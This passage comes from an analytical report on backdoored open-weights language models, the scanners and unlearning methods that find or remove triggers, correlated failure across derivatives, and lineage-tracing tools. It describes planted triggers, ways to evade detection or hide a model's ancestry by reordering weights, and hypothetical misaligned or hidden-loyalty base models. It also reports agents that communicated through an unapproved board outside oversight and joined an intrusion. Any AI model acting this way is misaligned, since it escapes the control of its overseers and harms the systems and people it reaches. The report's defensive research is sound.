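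### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The other hard case looks like a trigger but may be unintentional. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of R1 on 50 programming tasks. The security company added irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry and location, in 121 combinations, and sent each prompt five times. Another language model judged how secure the code was. A person checked 85 of these judgements, and the judging model identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

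R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2 per cent of cases when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, compared with 19 per cent when the prompt had no such details. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

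The size of the Tibet effect is uncertain. Each combination produced only 250 answers, so chance alone could move a rate of 27 per cent by five or six points in either direction. CrowdStrike also appears to have picked the largest effect among many combinations, which tends to exaggerate it. Several politically sensitive subjects had a similar effect, which is better evidence than the single figure.

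CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as the explanation: training the model to follow the Communist Party's line may have given it negative associations with certain names, which could then affect unrelated work. If so, the insecure code is an accidental disposition, even though a particular word triggers it. The effect is also much weaker than in most deliberate implants, where the trigger raises the frequency of a response from almost never to most of the time.

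CrowdStrike found much the same pattern, often in a more extreme form, in DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama model. Since its weights came from Meta, the effect probably passed through R1's training data. Testing the original Llama on the same prompts would settle whether it did, but CrowdStrike doesn't name the two Western models it used for comparison, so it's unclear whether Llama was one of them.

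### Searching for triggers

Microsoft released a scanner for open-weights models in February 2026. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that models with implants tend to memorise the data used to plant them, and the scanner relies partly on this. It prompts the model to reproduce fragments of that data and picks out suspicious strings. It then checks whether any of them draws an unusual amount of the model's attention or makes the model's answer almost completely predictable. The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the implanted response.

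Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 implanted models and raised no false alarms. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. An implant that makes a model write many different kinds of insecure code is harder to find. Microsoft recommends the scanner only as one defence among several.

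The memorised data may also be hard to extract. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a model whose trigger was a prompt expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. They had it write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was about Harry Potter, and that one would not have set off the implant. They tested only the sampling idea, not Microsoft's complete scanner. False alarms would also matter if anyone scanned a whole repository. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in a thousand would flag nearly 1,900 of the 1.86 million models in the Hugging Face snapshot described earlier.

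Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the derivative's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless, since two unrelated clean derivatives of one base gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes a few clean derivatives for comparison and calculates

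z = (s − m)/σ,

where s is a token's score in the suspect model, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in the clean ones. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token with the highest z was "ledger". The top token belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary implants that Khilar tested in two small models.

Attackers who knew about this method of finding the trigger could defeat it, and one kind of attack did so without weakening the implant. Khilar tested no models much larger than a billion parameters. Finding the trigger this way also doesn't show how to remove the implant. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the implant still worked 97 per cent of the time.

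The method has a more basic difficulty with inherited implants, because it needs a trusted base model to subtract. It can expose something the maker of a derivative added, but an implant already in the base is in both sets of weights, so much of it cancels out. Khilar also cites mathematical results showing that someone who constructs certain kinds of network directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will find. Those results cover simpler networks than language models.

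*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses implants in base models. Fine-tuning changes how a model represents text, so a warning sign found in the base model's outputs may no longer match the derivative's, but the trigger words stay the same. Patronus therefore searches for words that make the model's representations of very different texts more similar. In an implanted version of BERT, an early language model, the similarity between texts was 0.99 with the trigger and 0.69 without it. An operator can then block inputs that contain the trigger or retrain the model to ignore it.

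In tests with 15 models and nine tasks, Patronus found at least 98.3 per cent of implants. But it searches a list of 7,000 words, so it would probably miss any trigger that isn't on the list. Wen and colleagues' trigger, for example, was a property of the whole input rather than a word. Triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, are also hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the planted response, managed to reconstruct such triggers for toy implants but failed in more realistic settings.

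### Removing an implant without knowing its trigger

A developer may be able to remove an implant without finding it. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models that each contained several implants, such as switching to French or writing in capitals. They trained a model to ignore one trigger and then tested the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the switch to German or either of the implants that controlled capital letters also removed the switch to French. A control trained on the same amount of clean text, about 84 million tokens, kept all its implants.

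Removing other implanted behaviours hardly affected the implants that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". All the triggers in the study consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that kind. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this, and that an attacker could use their findings to design implants that the method misses.

Their results suggest a defence in which a developer adds a harmless implant with a known trigger and then removes it, hoping to remove any unknown one as well. Huang and colleagues tested this in 115 experiments with a Qwen3 agent that had learned actions such as deleting files or transferring money. Adding the second implant erased about 56 per cent of the originals. In some of the other runs, the old trigger began to set off the new response. Training the agent to ignore the new trigger then removed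 nearly all the remaining originals. In 35 of the 40 runs that the researchers examined in detail, the original's success rate fell below 5 per cent.

The procedure was less reliable when a model had several implants, and its first step then erased only about 36 per cent of them. Even after successful removal, traces of the old trigger remained in the model's activations, much as Jain and colleagues' story-writing models kept some ability to write twists. The same defence failed completely on the retriever in *Backdoor in the Loop*, where researchers removed the implant they had added but the original stayed.

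### Implants in released models

None of these studies documents a deliberate malicious implant in a widely used open-weights release, but they do mention released models whose makers disclosed the implants. The makers of Gaperon, a family of French and English models, and of Apertus deliberately put triggers into their pretraining data, which gives researchers realistic models to study. Zhao and colleagues also cite PoisonGPT, a doctored model that the company Mithril Security uploaded to Hugging Face and then wrote about.

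The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no such implant exists. The available scanners have worked mainly on small models with implants that researchers planted themselves, and an implant causes no harm that anyone could report until someone types its trigger.

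## How far one model's flaws reach, and whether its derivatives fail together

Premise 1 is that one base model has many derivatives in use, and premise 3 is that their shared flaws can cause harm in many systems at once. A base model's footprint is all the systems in use whose behaviour depends on it. Nobody can observe a whole footprint, so researchers usually count repositories and downloads. The number of running copies and the number of decisions they affect would be more informative, but few people outside the companies that run the models know either.

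### Repositories

In *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, published that August, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen. According to the passage that Constellation Research quotes, this was 2.6 times the total for Meta and 4.7 times the number for its Llama models alone, which implies about 58,000 and 32,000 derivatives. Google's models had 82,506. Developers had added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day since January. *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网, 2026) reported that the Qwen total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, so the pace had hardly changed.

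Alibaba's own count is about twice as high. The company said the more than 460 Qwen models it had released had led to over 300,000 derivatives (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*).

Two differences in counting could explain most of the gap. One is which platforms are included. CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, counts 151,448 derivatives "on Hugging Face alone", and Alibaba also publishes Qwen on its own platform, ModelScope. Alibaba's download figure is also higher, at 3 billion in six months, compared with the 2.045 billion that 华尔街见闻 reports from Hugging Face data in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

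The other difference is the definition of a derivative. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag was included. If that ratio still held in August, counting by tag would have given about 268,000 on Hugging Face alone. A tag is weaker evidence of descent than a declared parent, since an uploader might add it to a model that was only trained on Qwen's outputs.

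*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter definition. It counts a derivative only if it declares a parent from a list of about 1,500 leading models and has more than five downloads, and it excludes files merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. By this measure, 69 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026 came from Qwen, up from 1 per cent in January 2024. The filter still let through a burst of spam in June 2024.

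So premise 1 is true of repositories by any of these definitions, at least for a family as popular as Qwen. It's harder to establish how many of those derivatives anyone uses.

### Downloads, running copies and decisions

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, whether it comes from a person or a program. Lambert and Brand explain why download counts can greatly overstate or understate use. An automated software test that fetches the same small model every hour adds about 720 downloads a month without serving any users. But a company can download a model once, copy it to a thousand machines and never contact Hugging Face again.

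People download derivatives as well as originals. *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an AI-written analysis from The Stochastic Parrot, traced each language model's declared parents back to the original base and credited its downloads to that base's developer. By this count, Qwen's share rose from 7 per cent in July 2024 to 51 per cent in September 2026. Other people's copies, including quantizations, fine-tuned models and adapters, received 38 per cent of those Qwen downloads. That is roughly 170 million downloads in the 30-day period, an estimate based on the analysis's figures for Meta of 40.8 million downloads and a 4.6 per cent share.

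The proportion varies widely between developers. Other people's copies accounted for 70 per cent of downloads of Mistral's models but only 8 per cent of downloads of OpenAI's.

No public source counts running copies, but OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models hosted by many companies, records how many tokens each model processes, which is closer to a measure of use than downloads are. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models handled 31.1 per cent of the tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data on open models, and Xiaomi's handled 27.2 per cent. Xiaomi had released its main model only the month before and had no comparable share of downloads. Meta's share of tokens had been zero since August 2025, although its Llama models were still second in total downloads.

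DeepSeek shows how poorly the number of derivative repositories predicts a model family's use. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, it had about 6,000 derivatives when Qwen had over 113,000. People mostly used DeepSeek's own large models, and a flaw in one of those could affect many customers without passing through any derivative. OpenRouter's data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so they may understate the use of a family like Qwen, whose use is spread over many models. They also omit use by companies that run models on their own machines.

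The number of decisions affected matters most for harm, and it can be unrelated to the other measures. Suppose a bank uses one unpublished derivative to assess a million loan applications a year, while 10,000 hobbyists each publish a derivative that writes jokes. A count of repositories would include the 10,000 hobbyist models but not the bank's. Many companies don't disclose which model their product uses, so outsiders can't correct the count by adding up known uses.

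### Concentration and quantized copies

The strongest numerical objection to premise 1 is that hardly anyone downloads most repositories. By August 2026 Hugging Face hosted 2.96 million public models. According to 华尔街见闻, 85.6 per cent of them had fewer than 200 downloads, and 1.5 per cent of repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. If Qwen's 151,448 derivatives followed the same pattern, about 2,300 of them would receive nearly all of their downloads.

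Even 2,300 derivatives in real use, far fewer than 151,448, would be enough for premise 1. The comparison is also rough, because the platform-wide figures cover every kind of model. One of the most popular, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. It is a small model that converts text into numbers for search and similar tasks, and it doesn't hold conversations. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads in the site's history. Downloads could be distributed quite differently among derivatives of large language models.

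Many derivatives are also only quantized copies. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, gives 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on local machines. Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of them. If the total of 151,448 includes all these conversions, they make up nearly a fifth of it, and GGUF is not the only quantized format. Several people may convert the same model, which adds repositories but no new behaviour.

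Leaving such copies out makes sense in a study of innovation but not in a study of inherited flaws, because a successful quantization preserves nearly everything about its parent. People also use these files heavily. 华尔街见闻 reports about 39.6 million GGUF downloads a month for Qwen, more than five times the number for Llama. A hundred quantized copies of one model therefore add little variety, but each can expose new users to the original model's flaw.

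These copies have made a few intermediaries important. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of developers who specialise in quantizing and adapting base models. One of them, Unsloth, publishes quantized models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, and the August report ranks it as the third-largest source of derivatives. If Unsloth made a mistake when converting a popular model, everyone who used that file would share a fault that the original did not have. IBM's Granite family is similarly concentrated, with 128 of its 146 derivatives descending from two fine-tuned models.

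Large companies adapt other developers' models too. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organizations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized, converted or adapted from Chinese models. A customer who chooses suppliers in different countries may still end up with two versions of the same base model.

### What the Qwen models share

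Qwen includes more than 460 released models, so the average model has about 330 of the 151,448 derivatives, though the real distribution is certainly uneven. By May 2026, Lambert and Brand's data showed 206.8 million downloads for Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that also processes images, and 133.8 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both are widely used, but neither is the base of every Qwen derivative.

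How far a flaw reaches within the family depends on where it arose. If somebody planted a behaviour in the finished weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it could pass to that model's derivatives but not to a Qwen3 model that Alibaba trained separately. If the behaviour came from pretraining data that Alibaba used for a whole generation, it could appear in models of every size without any of them inheriting it from another.

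Models of one generation often share a tokenizer as well, including any tokens that rarely or never appeared in the pretraining data. Tokenizers may differ between generations. For example, Qwen3.8's vocabulary is much larger than Qwen3's, so a list of faulty tokens for one can't be reused as is for the other.

Alibaba's policies and post-training methods can also cause similar behaviour across the family, but they change over time. In Frank's tests of political censorship, for example, the newest Qwen models never refused but gave the most slanted answers. The Open Source Initiative argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that when a developer releases neither its data nor its code, its design decisions become the defaults for everyone downstream. That describes Qwen's derivatives fairly well, except that the defaults depend on which Qwen model each one was built from.

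For premise 1, the right unit is therefore usually a single released model, or a group of models with the same relevant training. By that standard, the widely cited total overstates how far most flaws reach, though a flaw in one popular model can still affect a very large number of derivatives.

### A worked example of correlated failure

Correlated failure means that many systems fail on the same inputs, or at the same time, because they share a cause. It changes how failures are distributed but doesn't necessarily raise their average number.

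Take 1,000 systems, each with a 0.6 per cent chance of failing during some period. The average number of failures is 1,000 × 0.006 = 6. If the systems fail independently, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is

√(1,000 × 0.006 × 0.994) ≈ 2.4.

Most periods would bring between three and nine failures. The chance of more than 20 is only about one in a million.

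Now suppose that all 1,000 systems are derivatives of one base. The base has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and each derivative of a flawed base has a 60 per cent chance of keeping the flaw and failing. The average is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.6 = 6, exactly as before. But if the base is sound, none of the systems fail, and if it is flawed, about 600 do. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

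0.99 × (0 − 6)² + 0.01 × [(600 − 6)² + 240] ≈ 3,566,

where 240 allows for some variation around 600. The standard deviation is about 60, or 25 times as large. The chance of more than 20 failures has risen from one in a million to one in a hundred.

In the example with a shared base, an observer would also have a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failures in a given period, compared with about one in 400 if the systems were independent. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of safety when all the systems depend on one base.

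Spreading the systems over more bases reduces the danger. With ten unrelated bases and 100 derivatives of each, the average is still six failures, but the standard deviation falls to about 19. The chance that at least one base is flawed rises to almost 10 per cent, but a single flawed base then causes about 60 failures. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether a flaw is specific to one Qwen model or common to the whole family.

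Whether 600 failures at once are worse than six failures in each of 100 periods depends on the kind of harm. If each failure spoils one customer's spreadsheet, the total damage is about the same. If the systems route ambulances, the simultaneous failures are far worse, because no neighbouring service can take over.

Correlation can also hurt individuals when nothing dramatic happens. The 2022 paper *Picking on the Same Person* dealt with this problem in decisions such as hiring. Suppose a base model would wrongly reject one qualified applicant in ten, and five employers use derivatives that each have a 60 per cent chance of repeating any particular mistake. Each employer then wrongly rejects 6 per cent of qualified applicants. All five reject the same person in

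0.1 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.8 per cent

of cases. If the employers made independent mistakes at the same 6 per cent rate, this would happen to fewer than one applicant in a million. Even five much less accurate independent systems, each wrongly rejecting 15 per cent, would all reject the same qualified applicant less than once in 10,000 cases. The shared base can thus make every employer more accurate and still leave more people with no employer willing to consider them. Researchers often call this kind of dependence on one algorithm a monoculture, after a field planted with a single crop.

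### Evidence that related models share errors

The examples assumed that 60 per cent of derivatives keep a flaw, but the actual proportion depends on the flaw and on how people modify the model. An unused token's row survives most fine-tuning nearly unchanged, whereas safety training often weakens after brief fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data. Ito and Takaguchi's four Japanese derivatives of Qwen differed so widely that a tester who looked at only one could have concluded that the censorship survives or that it disappears, depending on which one they chose.

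Biases also vary among models fine-tuned from the same base. Itzhak and colleagues found that a shared base made models' biases more alike, which supports premise 3. But the bias scores of their retrained OLMo and the released version had a correlation of 0.49, so one set accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. These two versions had the same base and nearly the same training, so most derivatives probably resemble one another less.

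Li and colleagues compared two related models, Llama-2-13B-chat and Vicuna-13B, and found that both failed on 955 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. If each model had failed on about 2,300 tokens and the failures were unrelated, they would have shared only about 165. The models therefore shared far more failures than chance would predict, but each also failed on many tokens that the other could handle.

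Some of those tokens would be hard for any language model, though. Unrelated models often make the same mistakes because their developers train them on similar web text, and because some questions have a tempting wrong answer. On a test with four options per question, two models whose mistakes were independent and evenly spread across the wrong options would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time when both were wrong. A higher rate would show that something led them to the same answer, but not that the cause was a shared base.

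To isolate the effect of a common base, a researcher should measure how often two derivatives of the same base fail together, then subtract the rate for two equally accurate models from different bases. Only the difference is evidence for premise 3. If unrelated models fail together almost as often, replacing half of the Qwen derivatives in an industry with Llama derivatives would add less protection than one would expect from their separate lineages.

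Attackers can exploit whatever similarity remains between a base model and its derivatives. An adversarial prompt, designed to make a model misbehave, generally transfers better from the base to its derivatives than to other models, though one that works reliably on the base may still fail on many derivatives. Published weights let attackers practise on the base for as long as they like, but they would still have to test the prompt on each product or accept that it will often fail.

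### When shared flaws cause harm at the same time

Systems with the same flaw may fail at different times. Suppose 600 systems share a tokenizer fault, and each receives a string that triggers it once every 1,000 days on average. There would be about 0.6 failures a day, spread across different operators. Each operator might treat its own case as an isolated mistake, and nobody would see that the failures were related unless the operators shared their records.

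Many systems can fail together only if they encounter the triggering input at about the same time. This could happen if a new product name suddenly appears in thousands of documents, or if an attacker puts a trigger on a web page that many search agents read. A planted behaviour could also be triggered by the date, so that every affected system with access to the date could respond without receiving any message.

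Differences in use reduce this kind of correlation even when the weights are the same. A derivative that sorts medical notes and one that completes code receive different text and different instructions from their operators. Many systems can also only produce text that a person then checks. However, a shared bias in loan assessments can harm people every day at many banks without any sudden event. In that case, "together" in premise 3 means that the same people lose out repeatedly.

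Premise 3 is therefore well supported as a claim about what can happen. Related models share flaws, and in some uses those flaws would cause correlated harm. The size of that harm depends mainly on how much of the flaws survive fine-tuning and on whether the systems receive the same inputs.

### From a shared flaw to a catastrophe

The argument is most serious for a base model that tends to pursue aims its developers don't want (a misaligned disposition) or secretly favours some person or organization over the people it works for (a hidden loyalty). If derivatives inherited either trait, many systems would have the same unwanted aim before anyone noticed. Hubinger described a similar scenario in 2020.

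Such a presence could be dangerous, but it would lead to catastrophe only if several other conditions were met. Enough derivatives would have to retain the trait in a form that still affected their actions. They would have to be capable of serious harm, and their operators would have to give them access to something important, such as a company's servers or money. Unless one system could do the damage alone, they would also have to coordinate.

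For illustration, suppose 100,000 derivatives of the base are running. If half retain the trait, 5 per cent of those are capable enough, and 10 per cent of those have dangerous access, the number of systems to worry about is

100,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 250.

These percentages are invented, and the last two would probably not be independent in reality. Operators are more likely to give wide access to a highly capable model than to a weak one, so the true number would be higher than multiplying the percentages gives. Even 250 well-placed systems could matter more than the other 99,750.

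Most downloads are of less capable models. According to 华尔街见闻, models with more than 100 billion parameters account for only 1 per cent of all downloads. These large models can be very capable. In a test of software engineering reported by 凤凰网, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69 per cent of the tasks, compared with 74 per cent for the best model tested. On a set of scientific tasks, however, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

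Coordination is the least certain step. A hidden loyalty may make it easier, because whoever planted it could publish a signal for every affected system to find. Misaligned systems without such a controller would have to find one another or respond independently to the same event. Copies of one model can coordinate in some conditions. Hugging Face's August report describes an autonomous agent's intrusion into the company's systems, which The AI Wire calls the first known case of its kind. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But those agents worked in one company's test environment. Derivatives run by different companies would usually have fewer ways to communicate, and fine-tuning might have changed their aims in different ways.

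Variety among derivatives also makes discovery more likely. Suppose that each of 1,000 derivatives has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of revealing the trait in a way that people recognise. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so within a year is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent.

Clumsy fine-tuning could expose a tendency that was hidden in the original model, and thousands of people would be studying its derivatives. This weakens Hubinger's expectation that no smaller incident would come first. But if the behaviour depends on a secret trigger that nobody has used, every derivative could pass its tests because none of the tests included the trigger. Somebody would also have to realise that a strange incident in one product came from the base model.

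Many of the copies of a base model that people use may differ little from one another. The Stochastic Parrot found that 62 per cent of Qwen's downloads were of files from Qwen's own account, and that many of the remaining files were quantized copies. People can still fine-tune a file after downloading it, but those who run it unchanged get every disposition of the released model, including any that fine-tuning would have removed.

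## Identifying the descendants of a flawed model

A developer who finds a serious flaw in a released model needs a list of the models that descend from it. Premise 4, that nobody can draw up a complete list, is true if one missing copy on a laptop makes the list incomplete. So it matters more which derivatives an investigator can find and what access the search requires.

### Base-model tags and model cards

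Uploaders to Hugging Face can add a metadata tag that names the base model and the type of change they made to it. They can also describe the model's uses, performance and risks in a free-text model card. The tag is optional, and Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that nothing checks whether it is correct. Even a well-meaning uploader may forget the tag, enter the wrong parent or re-upload somebody else's file without its history.

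Anyone can find a flawed base model's declared descendants by following the tags down from it, which is how Laufer and colleagues built their family trees. They also mention HuggingGraph, a map of the language-model supply chain with 402,654 nodes. It also relies on Hugging Face's data, so it probably misses many of the same undeclared parents.

One missing tag can hide a whole branch. In the Granite family, 128 of the 146 derivatives descend from two fine-tuned models. If the makers of those two had left out the tag, a search starting from IBM's base would have found only 16 derivatives. Gaps also add up over generations. Suppose uploaders declare the parent correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another. A search from the base then reaches a model five steps down with a probability of

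0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent.

The 90 per cent is invented, and the tags can't supply the real figure because they don't show how many are missing.

Licences can also change from parent to child. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 parent-child links and found that the child had a different licence in 14.98 per cent of them. Most of these changes were from restrictive or commercial licences to looser ones. For example, when the child of a model under Google's Gemma licence had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, which would have shown the next user where the model came from. Licence conditions are therefore a weak way to ensure that a record of ancestry stays with a model.

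A derivative's model card was on average about half as long as its parent's, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30 per cent of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Automation may help record lineage if the software fills in the parent's name when the user would have forgotten it. But a warning that the original developer wrote by hand can easily disappear.

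These measurements cover only metadata, so they don't show how much the models' behaviour changed. A child with a new licence and a two-line model card may have every flaw of its parent. The trees can also separate models whose flaws have the same cause. Laufer and colleagues put Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B in different families because Alibaba released each as a base model. If both had the same flaw from the same pretraining data, an investigator following the tags in one family would never find the other model.

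### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

A company that downloads a model and modifies it for its own use has no reason to publish a page about the modified model. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weights models. The committees began the investigation in April and used three companies as case studies.

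Two of the companies were using Chinese models at scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a fine-tuned model summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Even this answer doesn't list the model files DoorDash runs, because it leaves out cheaper uses and a family can include many models.

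The committees found that such use is widespread but hard to track, because a company can download weights without any commercial relationship with the developer. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so Alibaba could not have found Airbnb's derivatives in its sales records. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that spending figures can therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use the technology.

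The third company, Anysphere, makes the programming tool Cursor. It built Composer 2, Cursor's main proprietary model, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the committees, the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Customers could use Composer 2 without knowing that a flaw in Moonshot's model might affect them.

Ito and Takaguchi found that Japanese derivatives of Qwen ranged from heavily censored to almost uncensored, so the committees' chairmen overstate the case when they write in their foreword that an adapted and renamed model carries the original's training and behaviour into each new product. Their claim that derivatives are much harder to trace than foreign equipment on a network is more convincing. They are concerned about dependence on China, but a flaw in an American open-weights model would be just as hard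 to trace.

Of the report's 12 recommendations, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists two that deal directly with this problem: a standard for documenting where models come from, and an AI bill of materials, which is an inventory of a system's components. With such an inventory for Composer 2, Cursor's customers could have searched for Moonshot's name. The inventory would be only as complete as the information each supplier received from the one before.

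### Lineage behind a country label

A company whose inventory lists only publishers can miss a model's descent from a flawed base model, even when the publisher has disclosed it. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied Nemotron, a family of models from the American company NVIDIA. NVIDIA built some of these models on its own base weights, some on Meta's Llama and many on Alibaba's Qwen, and documented which was which. A company that searched its inventory for "Alibaba" after learning of a flaw in Qwen would miss the Nemotron models built on Qwen, 27 of which appear in one of the study's catalogues.

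In its summary of the study it carried out with the firm VAIL, the networking company Cisco recommends a fuller bill of materials. The bill would record the base model and method of derivation, the main datasets, any models that generated training data or acted as teachers, and anyone who still has access after release. The entries on training data matter because a model can inherit a flaw from a teacher's outputs as well as from a base model's weights.

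NVIDIA's disclosures made the study possible because the researchers could check their technical tests against a known answer. An investigator who suspects that a record is false or missing has to rely on the tests alone.

### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, which makes descent easy to detect for anyone who has both files. Treat each model's weights as one long list of numbers, and measure how closely the two lists point in the same direction by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose fine-tuning adds a change Δ that is 5 per cent as long as θ₀ and perpendicular to it. The cosine between base and derivative is then

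1/√(1 + 0.05²) ≈ 0.999.

Two lists of n independent random numbers centred on zero typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in size. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that is 1/4,096, or about 0.0002. Real weights aren't purely random, but the gap between related and unrelated models is so wide that the error in this approximation hardly matters.

In April 2026 Cisco released a free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, that combines this comparison with four others. These cover the angles between embedding rows, the lengths of those rows, the small layers that rescale a model's activations, and how the size of the weights varies with depth. The tool leaves the tokenizer out of the final score because unrelated models can share one. StableLM and Pythia, for example, both use the tokenizer from GPT-NeoX. A shared vocabulary is therefore much weaker evidence of descent than matching embedding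 rows.

Cisco tested the tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and it classified 107 of the 111 correctly. It identified all the ordinary fine-tuned and quantized derivatives, including those that another organization had released under a new name. The four errors involved drastic restructuring, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four narrower layers, or completely rebuilding the vocabulary. Cisco counts formal distillation as descent even though the student need not inherit any of the teacher's weights, which makes the relationship hard to detect by comparing weights.

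All four errors seem to have been related pairs that the tool missed, so it made no false matches among the 56 unrelated pairs. That is encouraging, but a tool with a false-match rate of 5 per cent would still have about a one in 18 chance of the same result. In a repository of two million models, a rate anywhere near that would produce far more false matches than real descendants.

Cisco's list of difficult cases also omits deliberate attempts to hide a model's ancestry. One simple method is to reorder the model's internal units consistently in every matrix. The model still gives exactly the same answers, but its entry-by-entry similarity to the base drops to near zero. Reordering doesn't change the lengths of the embedding rows or the angles between them, so at least two of Cisco's signals should still work. A more determined person might defeat those as well.

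When two derivatives of the same base are merged by averaging their weights, the test should still match the result to that base, because the average contains all of the base's weights. Identifying which two derivatives were merged is harder.

The tool can also search for the parent of a single unknown model. Cisco released it with stored fingerprints of about 150 base models, so the search can't identify a parent outside that set. The developer of a flawed base model has an easier task, because one model in every comparison is already known. In either case, the investigator needs the suspected model's weights, so nobody outside Anysphere could have run this test on Composer 2 without a copy of them.

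### Comparing behaviour

VAIL's test compares what models compute rather than what their files contain. It runs each model on the same fixed input and records its raw scores for the possible next tokens. It then uses these scores to calculate a fingerprint, which is a simplified description of how the model turns input into output. The investigator doesn't have to inspect the weights but does need the raw scores, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

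Chang and colleagues applied Cisco's and VAIL's tests to the Nemotron models. For each model, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours in a catalogue were Qwen models. They used the 15 nearest of 184 models for Cisco's test and the 100 nearest of 1,159 for VAIL's. The table gives the average share of neighbours that were Qwen models, with the lowest and highest individual results in brackets.

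| Base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco (weights) | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL (behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0.0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both tests ranked the three groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documentation. The connection to Qwen was still detectable after further training and a change of name.

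But the ranges in the table overlap heavily. Cisco's measure gave the same range, 7 to 33 per cent, for models built on Qwen and models built on NVIDIA's own weights. VAIL found no Qwen model among the 100 nearest neighbours of at least one Qwen-based model. An investigator could not use these shares to determine the ancestry of an individual Nemotron model. Comparing the model directly with its suspected parent, as in Cisco's test of 111 pairs, looks much more promising.

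NVIDIA's own base models also behaved more like Qwen than the catalogue average, although their weights were not unusually similar to Qwen's. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which may explain the similar behaviour, but Chang and colleagues could not rule out differences between the two catalogues and tests as the cause. If the training data is the cause, VAIL's test detects influence that doesn't come from descent. That would be a false match in a licence dispute, but it might help someone tracing a flaw, because a model trained on a flawed model's outputs may need checking too.

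### Telling parent from child

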